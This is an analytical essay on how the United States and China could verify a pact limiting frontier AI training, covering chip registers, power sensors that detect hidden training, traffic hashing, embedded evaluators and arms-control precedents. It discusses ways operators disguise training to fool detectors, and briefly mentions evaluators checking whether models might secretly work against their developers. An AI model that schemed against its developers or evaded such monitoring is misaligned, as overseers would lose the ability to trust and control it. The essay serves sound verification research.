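A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips use. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to search.

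Epoch AI combined satellite images with permits and company documents to find sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites. It traced the owners of more chips, linking 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Intelligence agencies can close part of this gap by intercepting messages and recruiting informants. Their evidence is harder to use in a dispute because showing it may expose the source, and a government accused on secret evidence can deny the charge.

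It is easier to count chips as they leave the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An international register could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. To cover China, the register would also have to include the factories that make Huawei's chips.

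Chips sold before the register began are the hardest to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the register records every new chip, the parties need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. They also expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips.

Inspectors could begin work immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Switched-off chips are the easiest to verify, because there is no computation to check. For this reason, in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would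 let the data centres turn back on for permitted work.

Each side could also check where the other's chips are by timing their replies to signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need stronger protection against tampering.

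China may reject such chips however secure they are, because a foreign government that could switch them off could use them as a weapon as well as for verification. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China distrusts Western verification technology, and cites a 2025 episode in which Nvidia faced a rebuke after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

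### Finding out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for how they are used. The data centre's operator declares all its work, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, then check whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

A site with 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If inspectors confirm 95% of that work, the other 5% is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too few for a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations but enough for one of 10²⁴. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to confirm more than 99% of the year's work.

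Measuring a chip's electricity use is one way to check that it is running the work its owner declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the electricity supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity, which was answering prompts or sitting idle, so that it would flag anything else.

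The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is an impressive result for one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. However, Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

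The detector also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, it raised the alarm during almost all idle time, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to witness the recording and later test the detector with work they know is training.

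Kimpson also summarises two other tests from 2026, in which detectors learned from examples to recognise AI training. The detectors were right 97% of the time in one test and 98% in the other. Detection fell much lower against some disguises they had not seen before, in one case to 43%. Researchers played the operators in all three tests, and a government trying to cheat could put far more effort into hiding its training.

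Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates to it, whereas answering a question requires sending out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128 and severely limiting how fast data can enter or leave each group. A link carrying one megabyte a second could send out more than 150,000 words of text every second, but it would take 23 days to send a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each. Developers can compress updates and are getting better at training across separate sites, so the limit would need a wide margin. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

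Re-running work gives more precise evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how inspectors could record all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre as hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from data, which changes if anybody alters the data. The steps are:

1. A tap on the cables hashes the traffic and records the time.
2. The operator stores the data and declares what work it came from.
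3. Inspectors later pick pieces of that work at random, and the operator produces the data, which must match the hashes.
4. A secure computer repeats the work and checks that it gives the declared result.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample of the declared work. If 1% of it is false, a random sample of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. If only 0.1% is false, the chance is 26%, but the false work at the 10,000-chip site would then be only about 10²³ operations a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the same standard, that a good system should either catch evasion or keep it too small to matter. These figures assume that repeating a false piece always exposes it. In practice, AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, so inspectors need to tell harmless variation from false declarations.

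Both sides also have to trust the secure computer, because it handles the operator's secrets and produces the inspectors' evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that separate machines repeat and cross-check each other's work, so that neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment. Any inspection still exposes some information, however. In early 1963, when on-site inspections also offered opportunities for spying, Moscow would accept three a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*.

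Companies are piloting these tools. Amodo, a British hardware company, is building a system that taps and re-runs work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running tests on racks of H100 servers with a government-funded team that tries to defeat the tools and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Attacks by such a team are a better guide to what would survive a hostile government than tests designed by the tools' makers.

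Chips could also provide evidence of what they computed. Nvidia's H100 has a feature called confidential computing, which can run a program in a sealed area and confirm which program it ran. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further and prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent reviews describe them as promising but impractical at the frontier.

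Chinese researchers co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. If Chinese engineers help to design a sensor, Beijing has less reason to suspect that it is used for spying.

### Asking the people who would know

A large secret AI project needs engineers, any of whom might disclose it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they require no new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are.

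If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. Whistleblowing could therefore become a weaker check if AI does more of the research, because fewer people would need to know about a violation. It is also likely to reveal less in China, where it is riskier.

Interviews let inspectors look for contradictions without waiting for someone to come forward. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, with the right to question staff and examine equipment. It compares starting an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing, but the comparison holds only if inspectors know about every site where a run could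 take place.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Scher and Thiergart's third claim, that a model's test results are genuine, is hard to check from outside. A company could submit a different model from the one it deploys, or leave out a bad result. A hash of the model's weights can show that the tested and deployed models are the same, but not that the tests were any good.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and see models during training, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. METR began working inside Anthropic in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

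| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Some information, for technical, security or property reasons |
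| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team has desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, and that Anthropic may share details of a model's architecture after an internal review if the stakes justify it. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

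Apollo works under tighter rules. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo's terms bar it from publishing anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

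Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers complained that the arrangements provide much less. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

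The other assessors have separate tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. They may learn a lot about OpenAI, but none is assigned to confirm how much compute OpenAI used or whether it slowed down.

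Beijing could learn from these evaluators' reports but could not rely on them in an agreement, because the companies choose the evaluators, decide what to redact and take part voluntarily. A treaty would need to guarantee access and let both governments approve the evaluators. To confirm that they were seeing everything, evaluators would also need to compare the projects they knew about with records of the company's chips and power use. Even then, they could vouch only for that company, not for a secret government laboratory.

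Redactions would be a harder problem, because a Chinese official cannot judge a conclusion if the American company has removed the evidence, and the company will not hand a rival its training methods. The parties could instead agree in advance on a few plain statements, such as "no training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations this quarter", and have evaluators from both countries check the evidence on site. A shared evaluator has a small commercial precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

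China would need an equivalent but does not have one. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that the rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories. A new Chinese framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. If China sent its own regulators instead, the United States would probably not believe them.

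### How quickly inspectors must notice

The time available to catch a violation depends on the breakout time, which is how long a cheating country needs to gain an advantage that matters. Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. A run of 10²⁴ would take about 3 days. The site would draw about 10 megawatts, as much as 8,000 American homes, which is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

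| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Power, if they are H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 81,000, as at Huawei's Horinger site | About 80 MW | 36 days | 4 days | 9 hours |

The other side must notice the violation and respond before the run ends. If it needs 60 days to confirm the evidence and act, it has about 230 days to detect the 10²⁶ run on 10,000 chips. Visiting every suspected site once a quarter would be enough. For the 10²⁴ run, even immediate detection would be too late, because the response takes 20 times as long as the run.

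Slow detection methods are also likely to miss a short run. Suppose spies and satellites together have a 20% chance each month of exposing the hidden site. The site would have a 12% chance of staying secret through a 290-day run and a 98% chance through a 3-day run. Baker and colleagues studied only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes the 3-day run.

To stop short training runs, an agreement would have to forbid the preparations for them. If keeping 10,000 unregistered chips were itself a violation, inspectors could catch the cheating side while it was still collecting them, which might take months. A chip register would therefore be more useful than any method of recognising training. The need for a register will grow if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, because a model that takes 290 days to train at the hidden site today would take 48 days next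 year and 8 the year after.

Known data centres need faster checks than hidden ones because they are much larger and could finish a run sooner. Horinger could complete the 10²⁶ run in 36 days, so an inspector who came once a quarter might arrive after it had finished. Sensors there would have to report continuously. Kimpson's sensors took seconds to raise an alarm, but the alarm showed only that the chip was doing something undeclared, which could be an innocent error. Most of the delay would come from people investigating the cause.

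## In what order should access, checks and limits come?

An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying a limit also learns where it is, how much power it needs and how heavily its owners use it. If the agreement fails, the owners can resume unrestricted training, but the other side keeps the information. The order of the steps therefore determines which party is exposed if the process stops halfway. Past negotiations suggest starting with a limit that each side can check from outside, and expanding access while that limit holds.

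### Why inspections can make a party less safe

Rivals seldom agree to avoid arms races, even though doing so could often save them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which state B could arm and state A could monitor it. B will comply with an agreement only if A has a good enough chance of catching violations. But if monitoring reveals too much about B's weaknesses, A will do better by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

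Suppose B would gain 10 from secret cheating if it worked and lose 30 if A caught it. B will comply if the chance of detection is at least 25%. Suppose also that A will break the agreement if inspections improve its prospects in a confrontation by more than 8. If each 10 percentage points of detection improves those prospects by 2, both sides will keep the agreement at any level of detection from 25% to 40%. If each 10 points improves them by 4, A will break the agreement at any level above 20%, so no level will keep both sides in it.

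Coe and Vaynman also proved that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A would learn of any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than if B had armed without a deal.

They tested the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Hussein had reason to obstruct them, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

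Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. But the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards.

Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The INF Treaty became possible only after the United States realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors anywhere at any time, and dropped its demand for the same access to Soviet sites.

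These arms races account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. The Iraqi case is the most worrying for AI, because a complying government still looked guilty.

### Where AI data centres fall

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell their military uses from civilian ones, and on "integration", meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspecting a widely used technology is likely to reveal other secrets.

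| Easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | Examples | What states achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, at first without inspections |
| No | No | Plants that make nuclear fuel | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Yes | Warships, military aircraft | Agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| No | Yes | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites | Almost nothing |

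Vaynman and Volpe call the last row a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into this zone because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread.

However, they rated AI as a whole, not data centres specifically. A data centre's place on the first scale depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on chips belongs in the third row, with warships, because inspectors can count chips without knowing how they are used. A ban on certain military uses of the same chips belongs in the dead zone. Data centres score high on the second scale in both cases, because one building may hold commercial products, research and intelligence work.

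A technology can also move between rows. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made limits possible, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from the record which mattered more.

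Governments could require the largest training runs to take place in buildings that do no military or intelligence work. Inspectors could then see a good deal there without learning much about anything else. The armed forces would need separate data centres, and the other side would want some assurance about those too.

### How suspicion can feed on itself

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that these difficulties make one another worse. He imagined a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint body monitor it. The agreement would set no cap, so either country could train as large a model as it liked, and only an undeclared run would break the rules.

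Each side would get warning of what the other was about to build. A government that expects any lead to be temporary should value this, but one that expects to win outright would not, because the warning would mainly help its rival.

Even under this agreement, each party might restrict what it shows for fear of spying, which would leave the other side in doubt. Opponents at home could then use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which would require more access and renew the fear of spying.

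Better technology might not help. Software that finds forbidden training in a data centre's records may also reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments and when its machines fail. Suppose, in the earlier example, that better software doubles the chance of detection from each visit but quadruples the value of everything else inspectors learn. Each 10-point increase in the chance of detection then improves A's prospects by 4 instead of 2, and a deal is no longer possible.

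Daley offers no measurements of this spiral, and the INF talks show that negotiators can reverse it. The sensor the Americans devised to identify banned missiles revealed no technical details of permitted ones. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability, and wants the inspected party to be able to check what the monitors collect and keep. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their method would work against a government.

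### Three inspections or seven

The dispute that prevented a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 shows why better instruments may not settle an argument about access. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites.

In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean explained that his side wanted one inspection for every five unexplained events a year. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 such events, which meant 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there might be 100, which meant 20. As instruments improved, Dean lowered his number to between eight and ten. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected the idea of a ratio and offered two or three.

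The two men also left their talks with different ideas of what Dean had said. Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer of about three, but Kennedy replied that there had been no such offer. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records a Soviet official saying that his leaders felt "hoodwinked".

By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, privately thought six would be enough. He expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year and thought intelligence might explain half of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*.

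Suppose that 25 events remain unexplained each year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 7 | 28% | 84% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |

Seismologists could estimate such figures but could not say which row was good enough. Even ten inspections are too few if one secret test would matter, but three might be enough to deter a long series if only a long series would matter. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* found that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered agreement. Daley draws on her work to argue that evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, and politicians choose among those that remain.

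Some Americans would probably have opposed any number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country had to keep testing to maintain its superiority. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered the same uncertainty and thought having no treaty was the greater risk (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight. In their view, hawks can block agreements mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side. Khrushchev's memoirs support this, since he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In the test-ban talks, domestic politics seems to explain Washington's position, and the danger of inspections seems to explain Moscow's.

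In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished after 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Both countries then moved their testing underground. Similarly, an AI agreement that limited only the most visible training runs would probably push developers toward smaller runs and other ways of improving models.

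### Who bears the risk in each order

| Order | Example | Who bears most of the risk | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before limits | Daley's declared training runs | The party with more to hide | The other side learns its secrets and never accepts a limit |
| Limits before checks | The test moratorium of 1958–61 | The party that keeps its word | The other side prepares in secret and restarts first |
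| Both growing together | The INF Treaty | Both, in smaller amounts | A dispute over one stage halts the rest |

The moratorium began as a Soviet offer in March 1958. Both sides hurried through more tests for seven months before it took effect, and it then lasted nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The two sides had not agreed on any monitoring system. American officials worried that the Soviets were testing secretly, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to end the moratorium.

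The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. The United States followed with underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A government that secretly prepared for the end of an AI freeze could gain a similar head start, because its data and code would be ready on the day it quit.

Putting checks first protects against this but exposes both parties in other ways. China might reveal that it has fewer working chips than Washington believes, a weakness of the kind Khrushchev wanted to hide. American companies might reveal methods that their rivals could copy. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that in 1961 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin insisted on general disarmament before any inspection. China might also want limits before checks, while the United States would want proof before it gave up any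 of its lead.

If access and limits grow together, each party can make its next disclosure depend on the other's next restraint. But disclosures are hard to match with restraints. A list of data centres and a month without large training runs have no common unit, so each party can claim that it has given more.

### A plausible order, step by step

The order below puts most of the checking first. Each move depends on what the parties have learned from the one before.

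| Step | What the parties must show first | What they cannot take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint technical tests | That both would value warning of the other's progress | Knowledge of how to fool the instruments |
| Exchanged declarations | Which figures the instruments can confirm | The location and size of important sites |
| Chip register | That the declarations fit outside estimates | Details of suppliers and hidden purchases |
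| Monitored declarations of training runs | That few chips are missing from the register | The timing of research and the weak points of the computers |
| Caps | That monitors catch planned violations in time | Progress lost while the cap lasted |

**Joint technical tests.** Engineers from both countries would try to hide forbidden training from the monitoring instruments and publish how often they succeeded. The tests could also show a country that wanted to cheat which methods work. The same concern arose in 1961 about a joint research programme that included muffled nuclear explosions. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, March 2*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw some validity in a possible Soviet objection that the explosions would teach the Americans how to evade a test ban. The parties could publish the detection rates but keep the evasion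 methods within a small joint panel.

Testing is a good first step partly because it remains useful if relations collapse. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* argues that a technical problem "once solved is never unsolved", while political progress can reverse almost overnight.

In January 1963 Soviet diplomats gave the Americans a list of 73 seismic stations, and the Americans gave them proposed sites for automatic stations. Moscow ended the talks two weeks later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Neither side lost much from the exchange, but a list of data centres would be more sensitive because an enemy could use it to choose targets for sabotage.

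A party could instead declare its total number of chips and hand over only a hash of the detailed list, with random characters added so that nobody could guess the contents. It would then reveal individual entries when inspectors asked for them. The hash would prevent the party from changing the list later, but not from leaving a site off the list to begin with.

**Chip register.** Outside estimates are still too rough to confirm a register, since Epoch AI could not link millions of frontier chips to a particular owner. Factory and sales records would have to account for more of those chips.

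The register would also show Washington how Chinese companies obtain chips despite American export controls. China would therefore need a promise that the United States would not use the register to close those routes, or at least an amnesty for chips it already had. Without either, Chinese officials would have a strong reason to leave smuggled chips off the list even if they meant to obey every later limit. American officials who discovered the omission might take it as a sign that China planned to cheat, much as they took Saddam Hussein's refusal to open his palaces to inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

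**Monitored declarations of training runs.** This is Daley's agreement, and it could be a stable place to stop, since both sides would keep receiving warnings. But the records would accumulate, and future software may extract more from them than anyone expects. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing to delete raw data after a few months, once inspectors had finished with it.

**Caps.** Before accepting a cap, each side could secretly stage agreed violations at its own monitored sites to test whether the inspectors noticed. If the inspectors caught all of 29 staged runs, the parties could be about 95% confident that inspectors would miss fewer than one in ten similar runs. The inspectors would also have to catch the runs before the models were finished because, as Daley points out, a later alarm gives no warning.

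This order's weakness is that no party accepts any limit until the fifth step. Suppose a party loses secrets worth 2 at each of the first four steps, the cap is worth 15, and the process has a 70% chance of continuing after each step. The party expects to lose about 5.1 and gain about 3.6, so it will not start. If each of those steps also brings warning worth 1, the expected loss falls to about 2.5 and starting becomes worthwhile.

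An early limit that needs no inspectors would help in the same way. For example, both countries could stop building data centres larger than 100 megawatts while their engineers tested the instruments. Satellites could check this, as they could check missile silos. The halt would preserve the American lead in compute, so China would probably insist on an expiry date.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

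The best precedent for testing checks before agreeing to limits is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades working out how to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. Sweden proposed the group in 1976 at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), a negotiating body in Geneva. Scientists from many countries practised exchanging seismic data and ran three large technical tests. The third began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996), while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. They finished the treaty in 1996 and based its monitoring system partly on the group's work.

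The group's work shows that rivals can do useful technical work together long before their governments are ready to sign an agreement. But its members mostly shared recordings of earthquakes, which revealed little about anyone's weapons. AI engineers could reveal almost as little in their own tests by running openly published models on chips in a third country. These tests would show whether the instruments work, but not how much the instruments would reveal inside a real laboratory.

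Twenty years would be too long for AI, because training is becoming more efficient so quickly. Even if instruments took only two years to develop, they could be ready for large data centres just as dangerous training moved to small ones. Daley recommends short cycles of testing and revision, which might begin unofficially or in each country separately.

The parties could save time by running the technical tests, declarations and chip register at the same time. But they would reveal more secrets before knowing whether the instruments worked, so this approach suits governments that worry more about AI than about spying by the other parties.

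In an emergency, governments could reverse the order by switching off the largest data centres first and letting owners restart each site once they accepted monitors. Owners would then reveal secrets only at the sites where they wanted to resume work. The shutdown would be extremely expensive, and governments would probably consider it only after a serious accident. How long it lasted would depend on whether engineers had already tested the monitors.

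## What happens when a party cheats, is wrongly accused or wants to leave?

Monitors will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If cheating is rare, most alarms may be false, and a party that punished the other after every alarm would wreck an agreement that both were keeping. But a party that waited until it was certain might act only after the cheat had finished its model. The best responses therefore start quickly and do little harm if the accusation is wrong. When a party leaves openly, the others also need enough warning to restart their own work.

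### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a party breaks the rules in 2% of months. Its rival's monitors catch 90% of violations but raise an alarm in 5% of clean months. Over 1,000 months, the results would look like this.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 months with a violation | 18 | 2 |
| 980 clean months | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (about 27%) are real. A second alarm from an independent and equally reliable source raises the chance that the alarm is real to 87%. Two sensors that misread the same unusual computation are not independent, so the second adds little evidence.

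An alarm is even less likely to indicate a real violation when the agreement is working well. If fear of detection reduced violations to 0.5% of months, only 8% of alarms would be real.

Clearing up a false alarm can take months. In August 1997, American officials suspected that a tremor came from a nuclear test at Russia's Arctic test site. Seismologists soon placed it under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, but the CIA took until November to conclude that it was almost certainly not a nuclear test.

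A real violation may not be the government's doing. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson name four sources of uncertainty between rivals: imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation, problems of control and deliberate misrepresentation. In an AI agreement, a sensor could misread a permitted job, or the two governments could disagree about whether reinforcement learning counts towards a limit on training. A company could exceed the limit against its government's orders. A government that had ordered the violation would probably give one of these explanations.

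### How much to forgive

In the earlier repeated game, each party restrained itself until the other raced, then raced forever. A single false alarm would therefore end restraint permanently, and with these monitors, two parties that always complied would have a 29% chance of getting through a year without one on either side. Tit-for-tat, in which each party copies the other's last observed move, is less drastic, but a false alarm about A still makes B race for a month. A races the month after in response, and they keep alternating. Each then averages a payoff of 2 a month instead of 3.

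Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod studied this problem in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). They found that a generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, is highly effective against players who have not adapted to errors. Against players who have adapted, cooperation returns even faster with a contrite version, which accepts punishment for its own mistaken defections without retaliating.

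Contrition would suit a government whose company had disobeyed it. It would not help after a false alarm, because the accused party knows it did nothing wrong and sees the punishment as an attack. In that case, the accuser has to be generous.

The payoffs determine how generous B can be. Let *x* be the share of alarms to which B responds by racing for one month. If A always complies, false alarms reduce its average payoff to 3 − 3(0.05*x*). If A always races, it averages 4 − 3(0.9*x*). A does at least as well by complying if *x* is about 0.39 or more. B can therefore ignore about 60% of alarms, provided that A is patient and cannot predict which ones. B could also answer every alarm with about 40% of the full penalty, which is easier to explain to a parliament than ignoring alarms at random.

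Downs and Rocke also favoured limited penalties in their later work on trade agreements. Governments sometimes break a rule under pressure at home, and a moderate penalty is one they can accept while staying in the agreement. Moderate penalties make sense for tariffs, but much less so for a violation that could produce a decisive lead, since a government might gladly accept the penalty to gain that lead.

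Forgiveness also encourages small violations. In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) found that the strategies that cope best with errors tend to be the most forgiving, and that this makes them easier to exploit. The table shows the chance of a response within three months under two rules, with the same monitors.

| What the accused party did | Respond to any alarm | Respond to two alarms in three months |
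| --- | --- | --- |
| Complied throughout | 14% | 0.7% |
| Cheated in one month | 91% | 9% |
| Cheated in all three | 99.9% | 97% |

The forgiving rule almost never punishes an innocent party and almost always catches one that cheats constantly, but a party that cheats every third month would usually get away with it.

Keeping a longer record solves this. If B responded only after five alarms in two years, it would have a 0.6% chance of punishing an innocent party and a more than 99% chance of catching one that cheats occasionally. But B may not be able to wait that long, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

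### Responses in order of severity

An AI agreement could set out responses of increasing severity, so that a party has options between doing nothing and ending the deal. The table compares each response with the training runs in the section on verification.

| Response | Likely speed | Compared with breakout time | Harm if the accusation is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | Days to begin, possibly years to finish | Does not stop a run of any length | Almost none |
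| Challenge inspection | About a week, if the parties agreed the rules beforehand | Could interrupt a 29-day run but not a 3-day one | Some lost secrets |
| Suspending the matching step | A day | Starts in time but does not itself stop the run | Small, if the step is reversible |
| Loss of trade or chip access | A day for rented chips, months for goods and new chips | Stops runs on rented chips, too slow for most others | Large, for both economies |
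| Resumed development | Weeks or months, plus the time to train a model | Fast enough against a small hidden site | A new race |
| Coercion | Hours or days, after long preparation | Could stop even a short run, if the attacker can find it | Possibly war |

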